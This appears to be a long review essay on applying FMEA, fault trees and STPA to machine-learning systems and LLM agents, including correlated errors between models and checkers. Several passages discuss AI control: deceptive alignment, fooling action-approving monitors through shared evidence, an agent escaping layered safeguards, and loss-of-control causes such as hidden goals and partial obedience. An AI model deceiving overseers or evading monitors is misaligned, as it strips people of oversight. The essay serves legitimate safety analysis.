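Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, ran into this problem on a larger scale. They reviewed 62 studies, about three quarters of which used FMEA, and collected 579 high-risk failure modes from the course of a patient's treatment. They had hoped to compare the results, but the studies overlapped too little. Some teams rated from 1 to 10, and others from 1 to 5 or 1 to 4. Some discussed each rating until they agreed, while others surveyed their members. The RPN threshold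 for a high-risk failure mode ranged from 20 to 300.

Even on a common scale, RPNs from different hospitals would not be comparable, because occurrence and difficulty of detection depend on how each hospital works. The same software error can deserve a 3 where two people check every plan and an 8 where nobody does. Hindmarsh and colleagues therefore advise against using another site's ratings at all. An RPN can help a team decide what to work on first, but a buyer can't use it in place of a benchmark score to compare two products.

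The review also found that most of the proposed remedies created more work. Of the studies, 62% recommended new or changed procedures, 54% checks, and 44% training. Very few redesigned the process so that the failure could no longer happen. Hospitals often had little choice, because only the vendor could change the equipment or software that caused the problem. The Radiation Planning Assistant's developers, by contrast, could change their own screens. A company that builds a product on someone else's language model is closer to the hospitals' position, although it can still change the software around the model.

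### FMEA of the development process

Engineers can also apply FMEA to the process of making a model. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the autonomous-vehicle developer Torc Robotics, adapt process FMEA, the version that car makers use for manufacturing, to machine learning. Their method covers eleven steps, from a request for data to feedback from the model in use.

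For each step, a ready-made table lists failure modes, causes and good practice. For example, if data collection takes too long, the developers may train a vehicle's model on data from the wrong season, so the data request should specify the season and weather. If the test data derive from the training data, the results will look too good, so they need an independently collected test set. The table also includes a warning against relying on one metric. A team fills in the ratings and assigns each action to a person.

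An FMEA of the training process gives developers a reason to look for problems before a test score reveals them. An FMEA of the finished product might list "model misses a pedestrian" without tracing the failure to a data request that left out snow. The table also suits safety assessors, who already know the format. Some technical standards for AI call for an FMEA of the training process but don't explain how to do one.

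Some of the table's entries are weak, however. The remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm is to tune its settings, and the remedy for preparing the data inadequately is to record what the developers did. A team that treated the table as a checklist could complete both steps and still have the wrong algorithm and inadequately prepared data.

Severity is also hard to rate this far from the user. Missing data on snow could be disastrous for a truck in Norway but irrelevant for a warehouse robot. A follow-up by Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), *The ML FMEA in Action*, addresses this with a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyzes the hazards of the whole system before turning to the data. It also adds a step for creating the correct answers or reward signals that the model learns from. Because the traditional rating criteria proved ambiguous, it adds new ones. The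 2025 paper left a proof of concept to future work. The 2026 paper gives examples from autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and calls the method "proven", but its abstract mentions no comparison with developers who did not use it.

FMEA had entered AI ethics several years earlier through internal audits. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, proposed a procedure for companies to audit their AI products before release. Auditors would use FMEA to decide which risks to test first. The worked examples came from an imaginary company, so they showed how the audit documents might fit together but not whether an audit would prevent harm.

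### Proposals and a first test for agents

Agents are harder to divide into components. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of faults in real agent software, found that failures rarely stay within one component. Analysts can use FMEA to trace an effect from one component to the next, but they still have to list the failure under the component where it began, and in some cases no component has obviously failed.

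In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose an "AI-FMEA" with failures at four levels: a technical component, the agent's cycle of deciding and acting, its conduct towards the outside world, and the network of agents and people around it. It is meant to cover cases such as a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician then follows. Their table lists twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls. For unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions and the lack of any way to undo a step, and the controls include a separate gate that the agent cannot switch off.

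The table is a sensible starting point for a company like the electronics shop, but it has no severity, occurrence or detection ratings. The paper's case studies test other reliability methods, on driverless cars and image classifiers. Nobody appears to have reported results from using AI-FMEA on a working agent.

The most extreme failures would be difficult to rate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes an illustrative entry for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. The entry lists severity as "catastrophic", occurrence as "low but non-zero", and the chance of detection as "extremely low". On the usual scales, severity and difficulty of detection would both be 10. An occurrence rating of 1 would then give an RPN of 100, below the radiotherapy team's threshold, and a rating of 2 would give 200, well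 above it. No test data can settle which rating is right, so the RPN adds nothing to the judgment that the failure would be terrible and hard to notice.

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used severity levels, an idea from FMEA, to sort warnings while an agent system was running, instead of searching the design for failures beforehand. They tested this only with synthetic data. The system checked accounting documents for fictional companies, and in 100 of its 220 runs the documents contained one planted error, such as a total that did not match the invoice.

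Monitoring programs produced 10,453 warnings. Fixed rules sent the 243 rated "critical" to people and left the other 10,210, rated "marginal", to automatic tracking. This reduced the number of warnings people had to read by a factor of 43. However, 220 of the 243 occurred because the simulation counted hidden computer files as missing documents. The monitors also could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones.

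The reason was that the system read every document as an invoice, a defect the experimenters already knew about. The defect produced more than 10,000 of the warnings and made the system useless for finding errors. The severity rules had classed each of those warnings as marginal, so none went to a person.

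## Fault trees and probability models applied to learned systems

The occurrence ratings in an FMEA are often guesses. With a fault tree, engineers can instead start from the failure rate allowed for the whole system and calculate how accurate the model must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The system can also brake, but Pai analyzes only the warning.

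### From a safety target to a miss rate

The derivation has five steps:

1. The pilots also look out for signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. US aviation guidance allows a minor failure at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average.
2. The fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system. The sign detector's share is 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai assumes an average of two signs per flight, so the target for each sign is 2 in 10,000.
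3. The network has time to examine 12 images before it is too late for the pilots to stop. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, so the system overlooks the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more.
4. Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, the probability that the system overlooks the sign is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.
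5. This probability reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1.

At a miss rate of 0.1, the formula gives about 5 overlooked signs in 100,000, a quarter of the target. This calculation gives the developers a reason to require that their network detect signs in at least 90% of test images. Pass marks on ordinary benchmarks rarely have this kind of justification.

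Pai also calculates how many test images they need. For a tolerance ε and a probability δ that the measured miss rate is off by more than ε, a standard inequality requires at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent images. With ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, this comes to 26,393. The inequality holds for any distribution of errors and is therefore pessimistic. The usual normal approximation would bring the number down to about 6,800.

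The result depends on judgments that other engineers might make differently. An earlier team had allowed the same network a miss rate of 0.19. Pai considers their justification weak and also corrects their fault tree. They had treated a missing warning as a loss of the whole warning function, but a warning can be missing while all the equipment is working.

### Whether the misses are random

A trained network that misses the sign in one image will miss it every time it receives exactly that image, whereas a burst disk fails at random. The probability of a miss comes from uncertainty about which images the camera will record. A miss rate of 0.1 therefore depends on the airports, weather and daylight in the test data as well as on the network, and it may change at an airport with more snow. For conventional software, aviation guidelines require a rigorous development process and do not use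 failure probabilities. Pai instead treats the network's poor performance as a basic event with a probability.

Independence is harder to defend because the 12 images come from one video. If low sun hides the sign in the first image, it will probably hide it in the second. Suppose low sun affects one approach in 100 and makes the network miss the sign in 70% of images, while on all other approaches the network misses it in 9.4%. The average miss rate is still 10%, so the network meets the requirement. But the system would overlook the sign on about 9 approaches in 1,000, more than 40 times the target.

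Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but replies that assuming independence serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must still test the finished system on realistic sequences of images, including against the target of 2 in 10,000. This is reasonable, but by the 3/*n* rule, that test requires about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. The derivation therefore gives developers a target but does little to reduce the final testing. It also assumes that the camera works and that there are no similar-looking signs, and it leaves false warnings for later work.

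*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) presents fault trees for a car that brakes if either of two networks raises an alarm. The first network detects obstacles, and the second detects images unlike those in the training data. The car fails to brake for an obstacle only if neither network raises an alarm, but a false alarm from either makes it brake needlessly. Choosing the two networks' settings together reduced the calculated risk by up to 42.3% without using more computing power.

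The calculation includes one shared cause of failure, which is that both networks run on the same processor and can delay each other. When both finish on time, though, it treats their errors as independent because the second network was trained separately. Engineers have known since the 1980s that separate development is a weak reason to expect independent errors.

### What independence is worth

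In the refund example, the number of wrong payments can rise tenfold if this assumption fails. With independent errors, the agent and the checker let through 5 wrong payments in 10,000 large requests. Suppose the agent still wrongly approves 1% of these requests and neither model does worse on its own test, but the checker misses half of the agent's errors instead of 5%. Together they then let through 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 50 wrong payments in 10,000.

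An AND gate can handle this if the analyst uses the right number. For any two events, independent or not,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies this formula to work that one model does and another accepts, and recommends directly measuring how much their errors overlap. It also mentions a study of monitors that approve an agent's actions. In that study, every reliable way of fooling the monitor used a shared source of evidence, like the forged courier's report in the shop.

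The shop can estimate the second probability without much trouble. If staff review 10,000 large requests, they should find about 100 wrong approvals and can count how many the checker passed. A count of 5 would put the true share between roughly 2% and 11%, which rules out 50%. If the failures were a thousand times rarer, a review of this size would probably find none.

### Separately written programs

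In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without communicating with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before the main run. The programs still often failed on the same inputs. A follow-up study traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry. The students had all found the same parts of the problem difficult.

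*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, there were 429 cases where two or more programs failed on the same input. About 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared errors came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

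Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on an average of 131. Ron and colleagues reasonably call this a practical benefit, but if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure in a million inputs. The benefit was also very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures, more than the average single program, presumably because two of their three members shared a mistake. A company that picks one group and tests it briefly may not find out whether it is one of those that fail.

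A larger study gave similar results on easier problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

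### Separately trained networks

The benefit of a second network depends on the correlation ρ between the errors of the two, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximate formula for two networks that each fail with a small probability *p*:

P(both fail) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*².

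If two networks each fail once in 1,000 images and their errors are independent, both fail on one image in a million. A correlation of 0.01 between their errors raises this rate to 11 in a million. A correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 600 in a million, so adding the second network prevents only 40% of the failures.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured such correlations for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or photographs. Networks trained on the same data had correlations between 0.71 and 0.74. With separate training data, different designs and different starting weights, the correlation was still 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Almost all of the reduction came from the separate data. Penalizing shared errors while training the letter networks brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

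Giving the networks different inputs helped more. In another experiment, five networks each received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25. The networks in these experiments were small and made many mistakes, so the figures may not apply to a modern car's vision system. Still, a shop that wants a more independent checker would probably do better to give the checker new evidence, such as a report directly from the courier, than to buy a second model and show it the same documents.

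Even if two networks failed independently, engineers would find it hard to prove. To get the full benefit of redundancy, they need ρ to be about as small as *p*. The uncertainty in a measured correlation is roughly 1/√*n* for *n* test cases, so they need around 1/*p*² cases to show that ρ is that small. If *p* is one in 1,000, that is a few million cases, about as many as they would need to test the pair directly. Gottschalk and colleagues had hoped that redundancy would reduce the test data for driverless cars from at least 1.5 trillion images to about 52 million, but that saving disappears if engineers have to demonstrate independence.

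### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which gives them another shared cause of error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

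Part of this last result could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would all give the right answer and the benchmark would mark them all wrong. The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail on a question, not how often both fail. This matters for a checker that works out its own answer and compares. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it were marked correct.

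*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. The weaker models would have lowered the vote's accuracy somewhat even without correlated errors, so correlation doesn't explain the whole gap.

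Adding checkers can increase wrong approvals. If each of several judge models has a 60% chance of accepting a certain kind of wrong answer, a majority of three will accept it 65% of the time, and a larger panel will accept it more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports this effect when judges share blind spots. It also reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often than those from weaker models. The shop would therefore have to repeat its review of wrong approvals whenever it upgraded the agent, even if it didn't change the checker.

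More encouraging evidence comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), in which the errors of three leading models used as judges overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some were too strict and others too lenient. The overlap is much lower than the multiple-choice results would suggest, perhaps because there are more ways to be wrong when judging a long report. It does not establish independence. If two unrelated judges each erred on 30% of items, about 18% of the items that either got wrong would be ones that both got wrong.

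Developers can also try to make errors differ. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write each formal specification in two deliberately different languages. The rate at which two wrong specifications agreed fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of programming tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. This still leaves a good deal of shared error for the fault tree to include.

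### Risk models for cyberattacks

In 2016 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people in every respect). They focused on one route, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, and based the tree on published arguments about the danger. They marked points where people could intervene and offered the tree as a foundation for later calculations.

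More recent work on cybercrime does have numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the organization SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they calculated

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

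They divided the probability that an attack succeeds into up to 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, as with an AND gate. They asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, so they did not have to assume that the steps were independent. They considered attack trees, the security version of fault trees, but decided against them because no single network could represent all possible victims and a detailed tree would have needed too many estimates.

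The model takes benchmark scores as inputs. Experts estimated each factor assuming that attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. This follows the advice in a companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, to treat a capability score as the start of a risk calculation, not its result.

Human experts provided estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed. Each had to make about 50 estimates, with a range for every one, then discuss them with the others and revise them. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five different experts.

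With the AI available in October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine models. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI, which cut off the highest losses and lowered the average.

Both the human and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware model for small businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed in places by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed widely among themselves. Their average for total risk lay above the middle half of the distribution because it was largely determined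 by a minority of very high values. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value.

The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Because all five were the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

Errors also multiply in this kind of model. If each of the four factors could be off by a factor of two, the expected loss could be off by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest comparing scenarios instead. Even the comparisons leave out how defenders would respond and assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards.

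### Loss of control

Murray and colleagues could start from records of past attacks, but no such records exist for a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside any human control. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes these scenarios as unprecedented by definition and concludes that early models will have to rely heavily on expert judgment. Murray and colleagues had a similar difficulty with types of attack that have never occurred, because the number of attackers without AI is zero and multiplying it by an estimated increase still gives zero.

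The steps are uncertain as well. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, published scenarios usually don't cover the whole chain from hazard to harm, and developers have no blueprint of a model's internal logic because training produced that logic. An analyst can find out why a tap is dry by following the pipe, but nobody can trace a model's decision to evade its monitors that way, so the analyst has to choose the causes from arguments about what a model might do. Barrett and Baum's tree is open to this objection, since it could not include a route to catastrophe that nobody had yet described.

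The available measurements provide at most part of what a fault tree needs. A hacking benchmark can show that a model is able to break out of a restricted computer, but the analyst also needs to know how often the model would try and whether anyone would stop it. Tests such as OpenAI's, which measured how often models exceed their authority, provide some evidence of how often a model would try, though it may recognize the test and behave differently.

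Assuming independence causes trouble here too. Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards against an agent that tries to escape, and each fails once in 100 attempts. The agent gets past all three once in a million attempts if they fail independently, but once in 100 if whatever defeats the first also defeats the other two. The developer can't tell from the individual failure rates which figure is closer to the truth.

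Murray and colleagues reply to such doubts that experts can see exactly where they disagree when they give explicit numbers, but not when they use descriptions such as "low risk". A company that releases a model has already judged the danger acceptable, so it has made a guess about the risk whether or not it writes one down. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* also points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert estimates for power plants.

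The comparison with nuclear power is only partly convincing, because reactor experts have decades of operating records for pumps and valves. An expert's estimate of the probability of losing control of AI has no comparable support, and a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement. The argument about disagreement is stronger. If one person puts the danger at one in a million and another at one in 100, they might find after each drawing the tree that they disagree only about whether the three safeguards share a weakness. They could then test this by attacking all three safeguards at once and counting how often all of them fail.

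## STPA applied to learned systems

An analyst using STPA examines commands and feedback without having to estimate how often a model will try to get past its safeguards. In a learned system, some commands come long before launch, from the people who choose the training data and decide whether the model is good enough.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024, since revised) applied STPA to three learned systems and turned the experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Shalaleh Rismani, the lead author of this study and of the 2022 interviews about FMEA and STPA, did most of the analysis.

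### Three systems, nine diagrams

The three systems leave people with different amounts of control:

- A Dutch hospital is developing a model that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. It runs in the background for research, and doctors do not yet use its warnings.
- Researchers in Canada are developing an algorithm that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. It uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns from rewards, and no person approves each dose.
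- Several companies offer text-to-image tools, which filmmakers can use to sketch scenes for a client.

Rismani learned about the sepsis model from its developers and a published paper, and about the insulin algorithm from regular meetings with two researchers over several months. For the image tools, Rismani interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. Rismani then set three boundaries for each system and drew a control diagram for each boundary.

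| System | Boundaries, with the number of unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Collecting data (9), developing the model (12), use by doctors (12) |
| Insulin controller | Dosing by the device (17), designing the algorithm (no count given), care of the patient (no count given) |
| Text-to-image tools | Preparing training data (22), combining the model with filters (16), making a storyboard (9) |

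The counts depend on how finely an analyst divides the commands, so they don't show that image tools are more dangerous than insulin pumps. The individual entries are more informative. One hazard in the sepsis project is that the training data include measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model could learn to recognize the doctor's suspicion and get an excellent test score, even though it is meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis.

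In the image tools, many of the problems arise between the team that sets requirements for the training data and the team that builds the product and its filters. If the first team has too many reviews to do and sends its requirements late, the second may go ahead with old filter settings chosen for a different product. Testing the image model alone would not reveal why the settings were wrong.

Rismani spent 10 to 12 hours analysing each boundary for the image tools, not counting the interviews and the workshop. Practitioners had complained in 2022 that hazard analysis was too slow for software teams. Rismani's hours suggest that the analysis itself is quick enough, at least for someone who already knows the method.

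### What carried over and what changed

Rismani and colleagues kept all four steps of STPA and found that the four types of unsafe control action needed almost no modification. They mainly changed what analysts put into the steps.

The studies that apply STPA to learned systems widened the list of losses. For the image tools, the losses are of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, none of which is an injury. This only partly extends the original method, because Leveson and Thomas already count a ruined reputation and leaked information as losses. PHASE adds published lists of social harms to help analysts who would otherwise think only of accidents and poor accuracy.

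They also drew the boundaries around the work of developing and using a model instead of around the model itself. Developers can choose the data, tests and filters, but can't directly choose what the model learns.

A third change allows for components that switch between controlling and being controlled. If doctors are free to ignore the model's sepsis warning, the warning is feedback, and doctors are at the top of the diagram. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the warning is a command, and the model moves above them. A false alarm then becomes an unsafe control action by the model. The software and its accuracy are the same in both diagrams, so an analyst can't draw the right one without knowing the hospital's policy.

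The last change adds a group of loss scenarios in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than the safeguards around it. Similar scenarios occur outside AI, although Rismani and colleagues call them unique to it. At Shell's Moerdijk plant, the catalyst changed while the company relied on old tests. That change took years, though, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight.

STPA was less helpful in explaining what happens inside a trained model. For the insulin device, the listed causes of a wrong dose include a badly designed reward, poor training, a faulty glucose monitor and a damaged pump. An FMEA could have found the problems with the monitor and pump. The entries about training resemble "algorithm error" in the radiotherapy tables, since they don't identify the patients or meals for which the algorithm would choose a dangerous dose. *RL-STPA* (2026), a separate adaptation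 for reinforcement learning, makes the related point that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, but analysts have to reinterpret them for a trained control policy.

Some of the hazards also break the rules in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. One is that the physician misunderstands the model's output, which is a cause of late treatment, not a hazard. Another is that the system "generates an unsafe image", although the handbook rules out the word "unsafe".

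Rismani and colleagues judged their own analyses. They report that PHASE covers the whole system, includes social harms, traces each harm to someone who can reduce it, and helps analysts follow changes over time. Rismani checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and a pilot with students led to improvements in the guideline. But no second analyst repeated the work independently, and the researchers don't report how many hazards were new to the developers or whether any led to a change in a product. They acknowledge that the result depends on the analyst and suggest that several people with different backgrounds compare their lists.

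### From a hazard to a limit on an agent's tools

The PHASE guideline stops before requirements are written. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and turns a hazard into rules that ordinary software can enforce.

One example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to the colleagues reveals details of the appointment. There is no attacker, and all three tools work as intended.

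The analysis goes from people to rules in five steps:

1. List the people affected, here the user and everyone invited to the meeting.
2. Ask what they value. The user values privacy, and the others want to hear about changes in time.
3. Invert these values to get the losses, which are leaked private information and late news of a change.
4. Look for behaviour that would cause a loss, such as an email with private details, and write requirements against it. Emails may include only essential details of the event unless the user authorizes more, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited about a change.
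5. Rewrite the requirements as specifications that a program can check. Event details are private to people who were not invited, information derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient is not allowed to have. Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every person invited.

A program outside the agent would intercept every use of a tool and apply one of four kinds of rule: block the action, require an action, allow the action without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. Doshi and colleagues would reserve confirmations for doubtful or serious cases, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them. The electronics shop's rule that the payment program must read the current order record before releasing a refund would be the kind that requires an action.

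Rules can conflict. One strict option that Doshi and colleagues mention is to block all emails once the agent has listed the events in the calendar. If a developer combined this with the duty to notify people, an agent that read the calendar and then moved a meeting would have to send an email that the program must block. Thomas's notation would expose this contradiction, which is the same kind as the train doors that must open and stay closed. A more flexible option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

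Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a formal model of the agent and its tools, written in Alloy, a logic-based language for describing systems. Alloy's analyzer checked every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that put private data into an outside email when the model lacked the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants under the rules.

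Within its limits, this result is stronger than passing tests on a thousand emails, because the analyzer covered every case. But it holds only if the data is labeled correctly. If a tool labels a medical appointment as public, the program will let it through. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, currently makes such labels optional, and Doshi and colleagues propose making them mandatory. They also suggest that company staff could limit agents to tools from trusted suppliers.

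Nobody has yet shown that the rules work on a real agent, and the program that would intercept the agent's actions is still only planned. The example also provides little evidence on whether STPA finds hazards that developers would miss, because the paper goes from losses to requirements without drawing a control diagram or listing unsafe control actions by type. Doshi and colleagues restrict the approach to agents with a narrow task because they think precise requirements are difficult to write for a general-purpose one.

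### Causes of lost control

A company also needs people who update the rules, notice when an agent is behaving badly and switch it off. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) groups the reasons they might not do so by part of a control loop. The loop consists of a human controller, a system that contains an AI, a way to send commands and a way to get information back. STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.

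| Part of the loop | Possible causes of lost control |
|---|---|
| How the controller decides | Safety rules are missing or out of date. The company depends on the system too much to switch it off. Officials relax a rule because no accident has happened yet. People decide too slowly. |
| What the controller believes | Training rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. The model learned a goal that the tests did not reveal. It is more or less capable than the controller thinks. Conditions have changed since the tests. |
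| The system that contains the AI | The AI obeys only some commands, gives its goals different priorities from the intended ones, or pursues other goals altogether. |
| Commands and feedback | A command or a piece of information is wrong, late or missing. |

Several of these causes would apply equally to a chemical plant. Others depend on what the model has learned, and for those the list can help an analyst identify the question to ask, but not answer it. Barrett and colleagues also count it as a loss of control when an AI refuses a command because obeying would put the system in a hazardous state, even though the refusal could prevent an accident.

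Barrett and colleagues consider whether STPA could help with an AI more capable than the people in charge of it. They point out that analysts have already used the method on organizations, in which a chief executive directs thousands of people who collectively know far more. But they accept that AI may differ in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive people, and they leave the question open for very advanced systems. They add that if no workable control structure exists for a proposed system, an analysis could still show designers that they should not build it.

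Barrett and colleagues offer the list as a prompt for analysts and do not claim it is complete. They tried it on one invented case, an intelligence agency's AI agent that searches chat messages for bomb threats. They found it easy to use, and many of its entries applied to the case. Since they had written the list themselves and did not compare the result with an analysis done without it, the trial shows only that someone can apply it. It also leaves out groups of agents, malicious people and the managers above the human controller.

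### Powers without a named holder

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines those managers. Fillingham also worked on the list of causes, so the two studies are not fully independent. An earlier STPA of a similar coding agent focused on the loss of secret information and found causes that a less structured search might miss.

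In a new study, Carlucci and colleagues examine an imaginary company that develops advanced models. Its engineers use one of these models as a coding agent that can change the company's own software. The researchers based the company's management on public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and laws in California and the EU. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

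Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods in parallel. One was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which engineers use to examine the plan for a system before they design it in detail. AI companies don't publish a single plan, so they wrote one from the documents. They then used it to make a table of 21 control relationships, in which each row lists who acts, what they do, what they act on, and what feedback they receive. They checked the rows for completeness and consistency and found about 50 gaps and other points to resolve.

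The documents describe technical protections in some detail but have much less about who is responsible for policy. Four governance actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model, or giving its work to a weaker model or to people, when confidence in it falls
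- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53 requires the risk assessments and incident reports, so an outsider might expect to find out who is responsible for them. The documents also don't state what feedback the responsible person would get for the access policy, the risk assessment or the power to pause. Someone may therefore have the authority to pause a model without any stated way of learning that a pause is necessary.

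The documents describe software that limits what the agent may do, but they don't name anyone who writes and updates those limits. Reviewers look at one change at a time, and nobody is clearly responsible for the combined effect of many small exceptions.

Carlucci and colleagues also report an imbalance of authority. An executive-level safety officer can widen the use of a model by approving temporary internal deployment before a full audit is complete, but the documents name no counterpart who can narrow it. Another row of their table complicates this finding by giving the same officer the power to authorize or restrict the scope of deployment. A gap remains in the power to pause a model already in use, which the documents mention without identifying who holds it.

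All of these are gaps in the public record. Carlucci and colleagues stress that real companies may fill every one of these roles without publishing it. The imaginary company also combines documents from several real ones, which may have created some of the inconsistencies. A regulator could use the table as a list of questions, but not as evidence that a particular company lacks control of its models.

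Public documents can also make a system look safer than it is. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a tool that helps a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The tool follows written legal rules and was not trained on data. Eight participants from the city's staff, civil society groups and the ombudsmen who handle complaints helped map how it works. They also helped identify hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, such as citizens being unable to challenge a wrong decision.

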